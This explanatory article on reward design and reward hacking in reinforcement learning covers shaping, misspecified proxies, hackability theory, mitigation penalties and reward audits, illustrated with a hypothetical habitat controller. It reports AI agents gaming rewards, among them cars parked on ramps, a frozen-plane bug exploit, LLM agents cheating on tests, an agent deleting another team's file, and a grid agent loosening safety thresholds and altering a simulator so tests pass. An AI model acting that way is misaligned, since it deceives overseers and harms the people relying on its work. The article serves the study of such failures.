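The movement score in the potential-field reward is calculated as if each person pushed the agent away, and is highest when the agent moves in the direction of the combined push. The agent earns reward at every step for moving in the right direction and does not lose it later. Despite its name, the reward is therefore not potential-based shaping, and the theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the goal unchanged.

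The potential-field agents nevertheless avoided infection for significantly longer than agents trained on any other reward. The constant reward, which most directly represents the goal of staying uninfected, did poorly. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs attribute this to how little guidance it gives, since the agent learns nothing about a bad position until it becomes infected. The discount factor of 0.96 probably made this worse, because rewards more than 17 steps away count for less than half their value, and an episode can last up to 512 steps.

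The researchers then removed parts of the potential-field reward one at a time. Survival fell significantly when they removed the direction of movement, the whole movement score or the reward for adherence. Removing the survival reward of 0.1 made no significant difference. The remaining terms are normally positive and, like the survival reward, stop at infection, so they can reward survival without it.

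Agents trained on the potential-field reward without its adherence term averaged only 0.41 adherence, whereas agents trained on the constant reward learned full adherence on their own. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs suggest that the many other signals made the benefit of precautions hard to detect. Adding a helpful reward for one behaviour can therefore make another harder to learn, even when the second carries no penalty.

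A simple hand-written rule still did better than the trained agents in the main comparison. It adheres fully and moves as far as it can from the nearest infected person. In a supplementary test on the same size of grid, it lasted 226 steps longer on average. One possible reason is that, in the published formula, an infected person across the grid affects the movement score as much as one beside the agent, while the rule responds only to the nearest one. The trained agents did beat the rule when the other people followed a regular routine between home and work, and when the agents could observe only people within 10 to 20 units.

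### Learning to survive in Minecraft

Researchers have also fine-tuned an agent to survive in Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and face hunger and hostile creatures. They started from a model that had learned from videos of people playing and then from rewards for obtaining a diamond pickaxe. The new reward combined survival with exploration:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
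| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Discovering a new patch of four by four blocks | 2 |
| Discovering a new biome (a type of terrain) | 100 |
| Each point of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

Discovering one new patch gives the same reward as surviving 10,000 steps, so the survival reward probably had little influence. The penalty for death is as large as the reward for 150 new patches, and death also ends exploration. The agent is rewarded only once for each patch, which stops it from circling between two of them. But the discovery reward still changes the goal, because an agent trained only to survive might do best by staying in a shelter.

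The trained agent reached new areas, avoided hostile creatures, drowning and falls, and changed its behaviour between day and night. The researchers started 70 per cent of episodes at night, because otherwise the agent would have died more often at night, restarted in daylight and had too little practice in the dark. They did not evaluate the agent thoroughly, so these observations show that it learned some survival skills but not how reliable they were.

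In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting items, from 1 for common materials to 25 for rare ones. The agent gathered items well but did not learn to eat or build shelter, even though staying alive would have raised its return by letting it collect more. It died of hunger or in attacks at night.

A third agent had to learn the steps towards making an iron sword. It lost 0.1 at every game tick and 50 for dying. Without discounting, an agent that expected to make no progress would lose less by dying immediately than by surviving for more than 500 ticks (25 seconds). In practice, the third agent either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random, and made no meaningful progress on the new task. The researchers did not report that it sought death.

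### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem guarantees that the added reward does not change which policy is best, but training may stop long before the agent finds that policy. A potential that is high for states in a dead end will draw the agent there, and the agent may need a great deal of experience to unlearn the mistake. In the habitat, a large potential for a full battery could teach the controller, early in training, to save power when the crew needs it.

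Adding a constant to the potential of every running state can affect early learning, although it leaves the order of policies unchanged. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal. A bicycle that falls over 500 metres from the goal then receives about 500 in that step, because the terminal potential is zero. This reward cancels the negative potential the bicycle started with, but a beginner may first learn that falling brings a large reward. By Wiewiora's result, this is equivalent to starting the learner with negative estimates for riding and an estimate of 0 for ending. Designers can avoid this by using 1,000 minus the distance, so that riding starts with the higher estimate.

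Some advice, such as "run the recycler while the sun is up", concerns actions and does not fit naturally into a score for states. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential can include the action, but the learned values are then too low by a different amount for each action, so the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a method for converting any advice into a potential turned out to alter the best policy. One remedy is to reduce the extra reward gradually to zero by the end of training.

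The software around the reward can also break the guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantee holds under common features of modern training, including reward normalisation and the reuse of stored experience. If the potential changes during training but stored steps keep their old extra rewards, those rewards may no longer cancel out.

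Clipping negative rewards to zero, one of the remedies for early termination, undoes the repair to the water-tank reward. In the hour when the controller drains the tank, its total reward is 0.58 − 2 − 5.95 = −7.37, which clipping raises to 0. In the next hour it receives 0.58 − 0.2 + 4 = 4.38, which clipping doesn't change. Keeping the tank full gives 0.58 − 1 = −0.42 an hour, which also becomes 0. With clipping, the controller therefore gets more reward for draining and refilling the tank than for keeping it full.

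When its terms cancel correctly, potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even if that policy is bad. If the habitat's reward makes it best to give the crew a quarter of their normal water, adding a potential based on crew health or water reserves will not change that. Similarly, if a fault makes the total reward for running the habitat lower than for stopping, shaping will not make it worthwhile to continue. In both cases, the designers need a reward or constraint that changes the best policy.

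## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised harder?

A flaw in a reward does no harm until a controller learns to exploit it. The habitat's controller can raise its reward by limiting the crew to a quarter of their normal water, but after brief training it may never have tried this and may run the habitat well. It is more likely to discover this strategy with longer training, a larger network or finer control over the plants. A more capable controller can therefore be worse for the crew, so good results from a weak controller are poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

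### Nine proxies in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiment on this question. They defined true rewards for four simulations but trained agents on nine flawed proxies. They varied the learner, mostly by changing the size of its neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the trained policies on the true reward.

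| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
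| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

The traffic simulation illustrates the three kinds of error in the proxies. Suppose its true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration. A proxy with the wrong weight measures both but penalises acceleration too little. A proxy with the wrong quantity replaces journey time with average speed. A proxy with the wrong scope measures speed on only part of the road network, such as the highways, so an agent can push congestion onto local streets.

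Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four wrong quantities and the single wrong scope. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a controller with a wrong weight still earns some reward for everything its designers want.

The average-speed proxy produced the clearest failure, in a simulation where a ramp joins a highway. The learned policy controls a few cars, and the many others behave like human drivers. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so nobody on the highway had to brake.

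Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 might travel at 22 metres per second. If the two stop on the ramp instead, they never arrive, but the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second. The proxy, average speed over all 22 cars, is then 22.7 metres per second, 3 per cent higher than if the two had merged.

Pan and colleagues call such a jump in behaviour a phase transition. An engineer who tested larger and larger networks but stopped just before the jump would have had little warning of it.

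Factors other than network size also affected true reward. In the traffic task, agents that could set their acceleration more finely earned less of it. In the epidemic task, agents that received more test results earned slightly less. The proxy score hardly changed in either case, so harder optimisation explains these results less well than it explains the results for network size.

Two of the five failures also depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the epidemic, the agent sets how strict the social-distancing rules are. A larger network tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the political cost of restricting people before they see many cases.

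In the blood-sugar simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true reward was the patient's expected bill. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than it saved. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles in the same simulator, making the patient's health the true objective and giving the agent a proxy that put the price of insulin first.

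### A survival reward that held up

In Riverraid, a plane flies along a river and scores points by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, then evaluated it on the game's points. Larger networks did better on both the proxy reward and the game's points, even though this seems a worse proxy than average speed because it penalises the main way of scoring. They steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also give points.

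The proxy held up because a plane that stays alive in this game normally keeps flying and so passes checkpoints. Some agents broke this link by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator's clock kept running. They collected the survival reward without meeting an enemy or needing to shoot. Similarly, the crew under the life-support controller lasted a long time but did not live normally, because the controller let their air run low for hours at a time.

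A second survival reward in the same game was for staying alive while moving smoothly, but its proxy penalised jerky movement too little. During training, both rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. The table counts this proxy as harmless, presumably because it records what happened as networks grew. Evidently, a proxy can be harmless as networks grow and still lead to a lower true reward as training continues.

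### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse and colleagues give a strict definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement on the proxy and is actually a loss.

Very few proxies pass this test once policies can act at random. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but reward the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe if every policy either always cleans a given room or never cleans it. It fails when policies can be random. One policy might clean the attic with a probability of 51 per cent and do nothing else, which scores 0.51 on both rewards. Another might clean the attic with a probability of 50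 per cent and always clean the kitchen, which scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the much worse policy higher.

Over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same condition applies when the set is limited to policies that score well on the proxy. If the set of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

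Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy then never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5. A survival reward similarly counts every hour as 1. If an hour in thin air is worth half a normal hour, the reward ranks 700 hours in thin air above 600 normal hours, although the 700 are worth only 350 normal hours.

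The definition doesn't measure how much true reward a bad policy change loses, or how likely training is to make that change. An unhackable proxy can also be useless. If a controller can't affect how long an episode lasts, a constant survival reward ranks all policies equally, which makes it unhackable but useless for choosing between them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are safe with high probability, or under limited optimisation.

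### What a missing quantity can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied proxies that leave out something relevant. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low when each further unit of a good thing adds less value than the one before and each further gain takes more from everything else.

Suppose the habitat has 12 kilowatt-hours to divide among air, water and heating in one hour. The true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, and the proxy leaves out the heating term.

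| Air, water, heating (kWh) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 (half the energy unused) | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

Using the idle energy raises both the proxy and the true value. After that, every gain on the proxy comes from taking energy away from heating. The final step raises the proxy by less than 0.02 and lowers the true value by 2.3. If the controller stopped learning at the second row, its designers would have good reason to trust the proxy.

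Leaving heating out of the reward does harm because heating and the plants compete for the same energy. It would do no harm if waste heat from the plants kept the crew warm. The harm also depends on how badly the crew needs the last of the heating. If the true value used square roots instead of logarithms, cutting the heating to nothing would lower it only from 6 to 4.9.

### Proxies that track the goal under ordinary behaviour

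Laidlaw and colleagues consider requiring an unhackable proxy too strict for practice. They start from a reference policy, such as the way human operators already run the habitat. They count a reward as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. They define reward hacking as a case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

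A reward for average speed can favour stopping on a ramp indefinitely, even if average speed correlates with short journeys among human drivers. Human drivers almost never stop this way, so the case has almost no influence on the correlation. An optimiser searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, however rare it is in ordinary driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, and a short calculation shows why it holds. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

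proxy = r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × (error)

Under the reference policy, the error is uncorrelated with the true reward, averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A new policy that visits situations in different proportions can raise the average error, but by no more than √χ². Here χ² is the average, over what the new policy does, of

(frequency under the new policy)/(frequency under the reference policy) − 1

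Rearranging gives the guarantee:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r

Suppose r = 0.8, and operators put the crew on a quarter ration in 1 per cent of hours, during emergencies. A new policy that does so in 2 per cent of hours, and otherwise changes nothing, has a χ² of about 0.01, so the guarantee subtracts only 0.06 standard deviations from the gain in the proxy. A policy that keeps the crew on a quarter ration all the time has a χ² of 99, and the guarantee subtracts about 6 standard deviations. If operators never used a quarter ration, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, and there is no guarantee.

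The method therefore trains the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². An agent that copies the reference policy gets no gain and no penalty, so in theory the agent never has to do worse than the reference policy, though it isn't guaranteed to do better.

Each result below is the median true reward from five training runs. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

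| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with similar actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, with similar situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did far worse than the reference policy every time. Keeping the agent's actions close to the reference policy's in each situation fixed this in the traffic task but brought no improvement in the epidemic or blood-sugar tasks. Small differences in actions can add up. For example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step can still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty for reaching different situations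 from the reference policy detects this.

Chatbot developers already penalise actions, usually using a different measure of distance, KL divergence. When a chatbot's episode is a single answer, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations. In a test on such a model, the reference policy earned a "true" reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy alone gave 9.16, compared with 16.81 when a KL penalty was added and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The "true" reward came from a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on directly because it too could be hacked.

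Staying close to a reference policy sacrifices more performance when the good policies are far from it. The method achieved 84 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic. In the habitat, a penalty for departing from the reference policy would discourage the quarter ration, but it would also discourage any efficient schedule that no operator had tried, including strategies like the ones a learned life-support controller used to beat an expert's design.

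Designers can't measure the true reward, so they also have to choose the size of the penalty without knowing r. The published results use the penalty size that scored best on the true reward for each method. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of sizes than the penalties on actions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### An argument that capable agents cause catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. The paper defines a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between the results of two agents that don't know what people want. The first also knows nothing about its environment. A robot like this falls over and lies there. The second understands its environment perfectly but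 maximises a reward unrelated to anything people want, and may rearrange the world to do so.

Their theorem gives the minimum information about people's wishes that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ D/p, where D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

Here v is the threshold, and u is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward. The smaller u is, the rarer good outcomes are. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried is p. Since any one safe outcome is probably out of reach, the reward has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes.

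With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes. They reason that writing down one outcome, with years of prompts and logs, might take terabytes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to write down. The two figures are close only if almost no conceivable outcome is safe.

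That could be true if the conceivable outcomes include every possible sequence of log entries, most of which are gibberish. But a short rule against gibberish would then exclude nearly all the unsafe outcomes. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules, because it assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, an agent in the habitat that knew it was bad for the crew to suffocate in hour 40 could not infer that it was also bad in hour 41.

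Another version of the theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of outcomes that have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay about as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That argument doesn't fit the habitat, where "the crew stays well" covers a vast number of detailed histories and a capable controller can almost always bring about one of them. So p is close to 1 for that group, and with the same v and u the theorem requires only about 2.3 bits.

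The assumption that ignorant behaviour is harmless also fails in the habitat, because random power settings would soon kill the crew. The argument fits systems that people can keep running without the agent. In the paper's example, an agent manages the software of an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid then has fewer small outages but a higher risk of a catastrophic one. This danger is plausible even if the theorem's assumptions are false. Designers could correct either flaw once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues answer that there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance.

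They propose two remedies. One is to keep updating the reward as people see what the agent does, since the theorem covers only rewards fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The other is to limit the agent's capability. They prove that, however little information is available about what people want, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than a policy chosen without that information, provided that the best policies chosen without it don't all turn out equally well. The proof doesn't show where to set the limit, and choosing the size of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty poses the same difficulty.

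### Discounting rewards that are uncertain

Instead of limiting the agent everywhere, designers can make it distrust the reward where the reward is doubtful. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, has the agent choose the action with the highest value of

μ/(1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the action's estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among several separately trained estimates, and σₕ is the disagreement among people who rate the action. The other letters are weights.

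Suppose λ = 1 and α = β = 0.5. An action worth 8, with disagreements of 1 and 3, scores 8/3, or about 2.7. An action worth 6, with two disagreements of 0.2, scores 6/1.2 = 5, so the agent chooses the second action.

In a six-by-six grid, the real goal gave a reward of 10, and a trap gave 4 each time the agent entered it but lowered the true return. An ordinary learner entered the trap about 16 times per episode and ended with an observed return of 57.8 and a true return of −19.8. When rewards were discounted for uncertainty, the agent almost never entered the trap, and its true return rose to −4.0. Estimating the uncertainty without acting on it helped little, and the agent still entered the trap 13.5 times per episode.

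The method assumes that people and models disagree most where the reward is most wrong. Singha built this disagreement into the experiment by programming its three simulated annotators to rate the trap differently. The method would miss the habitat's quarter ration, because the water meter is accurate and every estimate would show that the crew had used less water.

The formula also fails when values are negative, because uncertainty then raises the score. An action worth −10 scores −10 with no disagreement but about −3.3 with the disagreements of 1 and 3 from the earlier example, so the agent would prefer the uncertain action. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values, so it would not apply to a habitat whose costs exceed its survival reward.

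The results on walking robots are harder to interpret. On a two-legged walker, the discounted agent's return stayed near 110, while ordinary agents reached about 350. Singha treats 110 as the level of a stable walk and the higher returns as signs that the agents are exploiting the simulator. But by default the benchmark gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays upright. If the experiment kept that default, a robot that walks forward and earns a return of only 110 has fallen within about 110 steps, or less than a second.

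### Cheating by language-model agents

Language models know a great deal about a task before anyone trains them on its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine small grid tasks into text and gave them to four models from 2025. In five of the tasks, a hidden score measures what the designer wants and can differ from the reward the agent observes.

In one task, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalises it. All four models preferred the shortcut with or without a supervisor present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. This gap is weak evidence of gaming, because an agent gaming the reward would have avoided the shortcut under supervision. The prompts did not explain the aim of any task, so the models may not have known about the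 penalty.

Çağatan and Zhao used a grid version of the boat race to test whether a model fails because it lacks instructions. When they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, but a second model scored 48.4 without being told. Missing instructions therefore explain only part of the first model's failure.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, which widened the gap between the two scores at every size. They attribute this to poor exploration, in which a model that already knows a passable strategy settles on it before discovering a safer one. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, it was the stronger learners that found the exploit.

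The strongest current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the figure was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the cases. An agent had to free space on a shared disk and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Free space is easy to measure, but the objective left out the other team's work.

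These figures do not support the claim that more capable models consistently cheat more. They also do not contradict the results of Pan and colleagues, who compared networks of different sizes trained on the same reward, because commercial models differ in their rewards and training as well as their size.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models it examined on cybersecurity tests. It counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the rates ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent, and AISI thinks they depend largely on how developers train a model, not on capability alone. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

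The harm from cheating can grow even if models cheat no more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work. If a new model cheats half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

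## How can a reward function be checked before it is relied on?

Designers can find many faults in a reward function before training by calculating the returns of a few possible runs and checking whether the runs they prefer have higher returns. Other faults come from the learning software or from the way people tune rewards, and finding those takes experiments.

### Eight checks on rewards for driving

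In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. They examined ten of the publications in detail and wrote to the researchers for information missing from the papers.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward is for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers |
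| Order of runs | The reward ranks two runs differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that raises their return | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair bills | Not counted |
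| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 papers with a known design process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, step length or termination rules | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and one that fails a later check may have one. The last check is especially important for survival rewards. In one of the ten papers, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. This reward has no effect because the driving task never terminates, but readers can't tell that unless they know the termination rules.

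To check the order of runs, designers choose two runs that nearly everyone would rank the same way, calculate both returns and compare them. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car and 2 for being fully in the wrong lane. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, the undiscounted returns are:

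- Stay parked: 0
- Crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501
- Arrive safely: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The reward therefore ranks a certain crash far above not setting out. The collision penalty would have to exceed 501 to reverse this.

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but they failed the risk check. This check looks for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

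return when parked = p × (return on arrival) + (1 − p) × (return after a crash)

For LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, the three returns are −120, −31 and −516, which gives p ≈ 0.96. Driving scores better than parking as long as fewer than 4 per cent of 40-metre trips end in a crash, or about one crash per kilometre. This threshold is the lowest of the nine rewards, yet it is 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

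A realistic crash penalty can teach an untrained driving policy to stay parked, just as a large survival reward can teach a humanoid to stand still. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also warns that in a task as complex as driving, people cannot manually check every way a reward might encourage bad behaviour.

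### An audit of the habitat's reward

The habitat's designers can apply the same checks to four imagined runs of a 30-day mission:

| Run | Hours | Kilowatt-hours per hour | Litres per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown: no power for the air plant | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare survival: a quarter of the water ration | 720 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Healthy, at moderate cost | 720 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Wasteful: healthy, at twice the cost | 720 | 6 | 1.2 |

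They would rank the healthy run first, followed in order by the wasteful run, bare survival and early shutdown. The wasteful run comes second because, assuming supplies last, the crew stays well throughout. The next table gives the undiscounted returns with the usual weights of 0.1 per kilowatt-hour and 0.2 per litre. The last two columns add a penalty of 2 for each litre the crew's ration falls short.

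| Run | c = 0.4 | c = 1 | c = 1, shortage penalty | c = 2, shortage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −14 | 418 | 418 | 1,138 |
| Wasteful | −317 | 115 | 115 | 835 |
| Bare survival | 50 | 482 | −166 | 554 |
| Early shutdown | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Pairs in the right order | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

At c = 0.4, the survival reward is smaller than the ordinary hourly cost of 0.42, so losing the crew after four hours scores higher than keeping them healthy for a month.

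At c = 1, bare survival ranks first, and no positive weights can put the healthy run above it. The two runs last equally long and use the same energy, so the terms for c and energy cancel when their returns are compared. The healthy run uses 324 litres more water, so any positive water weight gives it the lower return. The designers therefore have to add the missing outcome to the reward.

Let s be the penalty per litre of shortage. With the usual resource weights, the designers' order requires:

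- s > 1.13, to put the wasteful run above bare survival
- c > 0.33 + 0.45s (approximately), to put bare survival above early shutdown.

The third setting breaks the second condition. If a fault made full rations impossible, the controller would earn more reward by ending the mission than by keeping the crew alive on short rations. Raising c to 2 fixes this, and discounting the returns at γ = 0.99 does not change the order.

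That reward still fails the risk check. Suppose the wasteful schedule is certain to keep the crew alive, while the efficient one has a probability q of losing them in the first four hours. The two schedules are equally good when

835 = (1 − q) × 1,138 + q × 7

which gives q ≈ 0.27. The controller would accept up to a 27 per cent chance of losing the crew to halve its resource use. To lower this to one in 10,000, the designers would have to raise c to about 4,200, which would make learning much harder. This is another reason to make the crew's air and water constraints.

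### Measuring agreement with people's rankings

Counting correctly ordered pairs leads to a general score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If P pairs of runs are in the order people prefer, Q pairs are in the opposite order and there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q)/(P + Q)

The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The four habitat settings score −0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score in tasks without an end, as long as the runs in each pair start the same way.

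The ranking can also include gambles, which lets the score detect some errors in how the reward function treats risk. In one driving example, a successful trip earns a reward of 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, although most people would rank it below.

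Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small simulated task. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw scores based on an "expert" ranking. That ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so it had none of the mistakes a person might make.

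In a later experiment with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) had 11 practitioners tune all eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the score, and 20 per cent if not. The second group had only five people, so one reward that worked every time and four that never did could produce its average. Tuning was also slow, taking 44 adjustments per person with the score and 50 without. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the score that an algorithm can use to fit a reward directly. In three standard tasks, this method did at least as well as the usual way of learning a reward from preferences.

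### Two small tasks that reveal a bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tasks for detecting the survival and termination biases described earlier in programs that learn from demonstrations or human preferences. Each task has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until the time limit, or move to the third, which ends the episode.

The agent gets a reward of +1 for every step in EarlyTerm+, so it should keep going, and −1 for every step in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop at once. A program that does well only in EarlyTerm+ is biased towards prolonging episodes, and one that does well only in EarlyTerm− is biased towards ending them.

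Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, a form of adversarial imitation learning. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. All three implement the same published method, so the differences came from the code.

Habitat engineers could run their own training code on both tasks. If the code still added a leftover offset of +2 to each reward, each −1 would become +1 and the agent would keep going in EarlyTerm−. If the code clipped negative rewards to zero, the agent would have no reason to stop. But the tasks would not reveal code that treats a time limit as a termination, because that error does not change the best action in either task.

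### Rewards fitted to one learner

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then tested the consequences in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry. Designers set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

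The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, the correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

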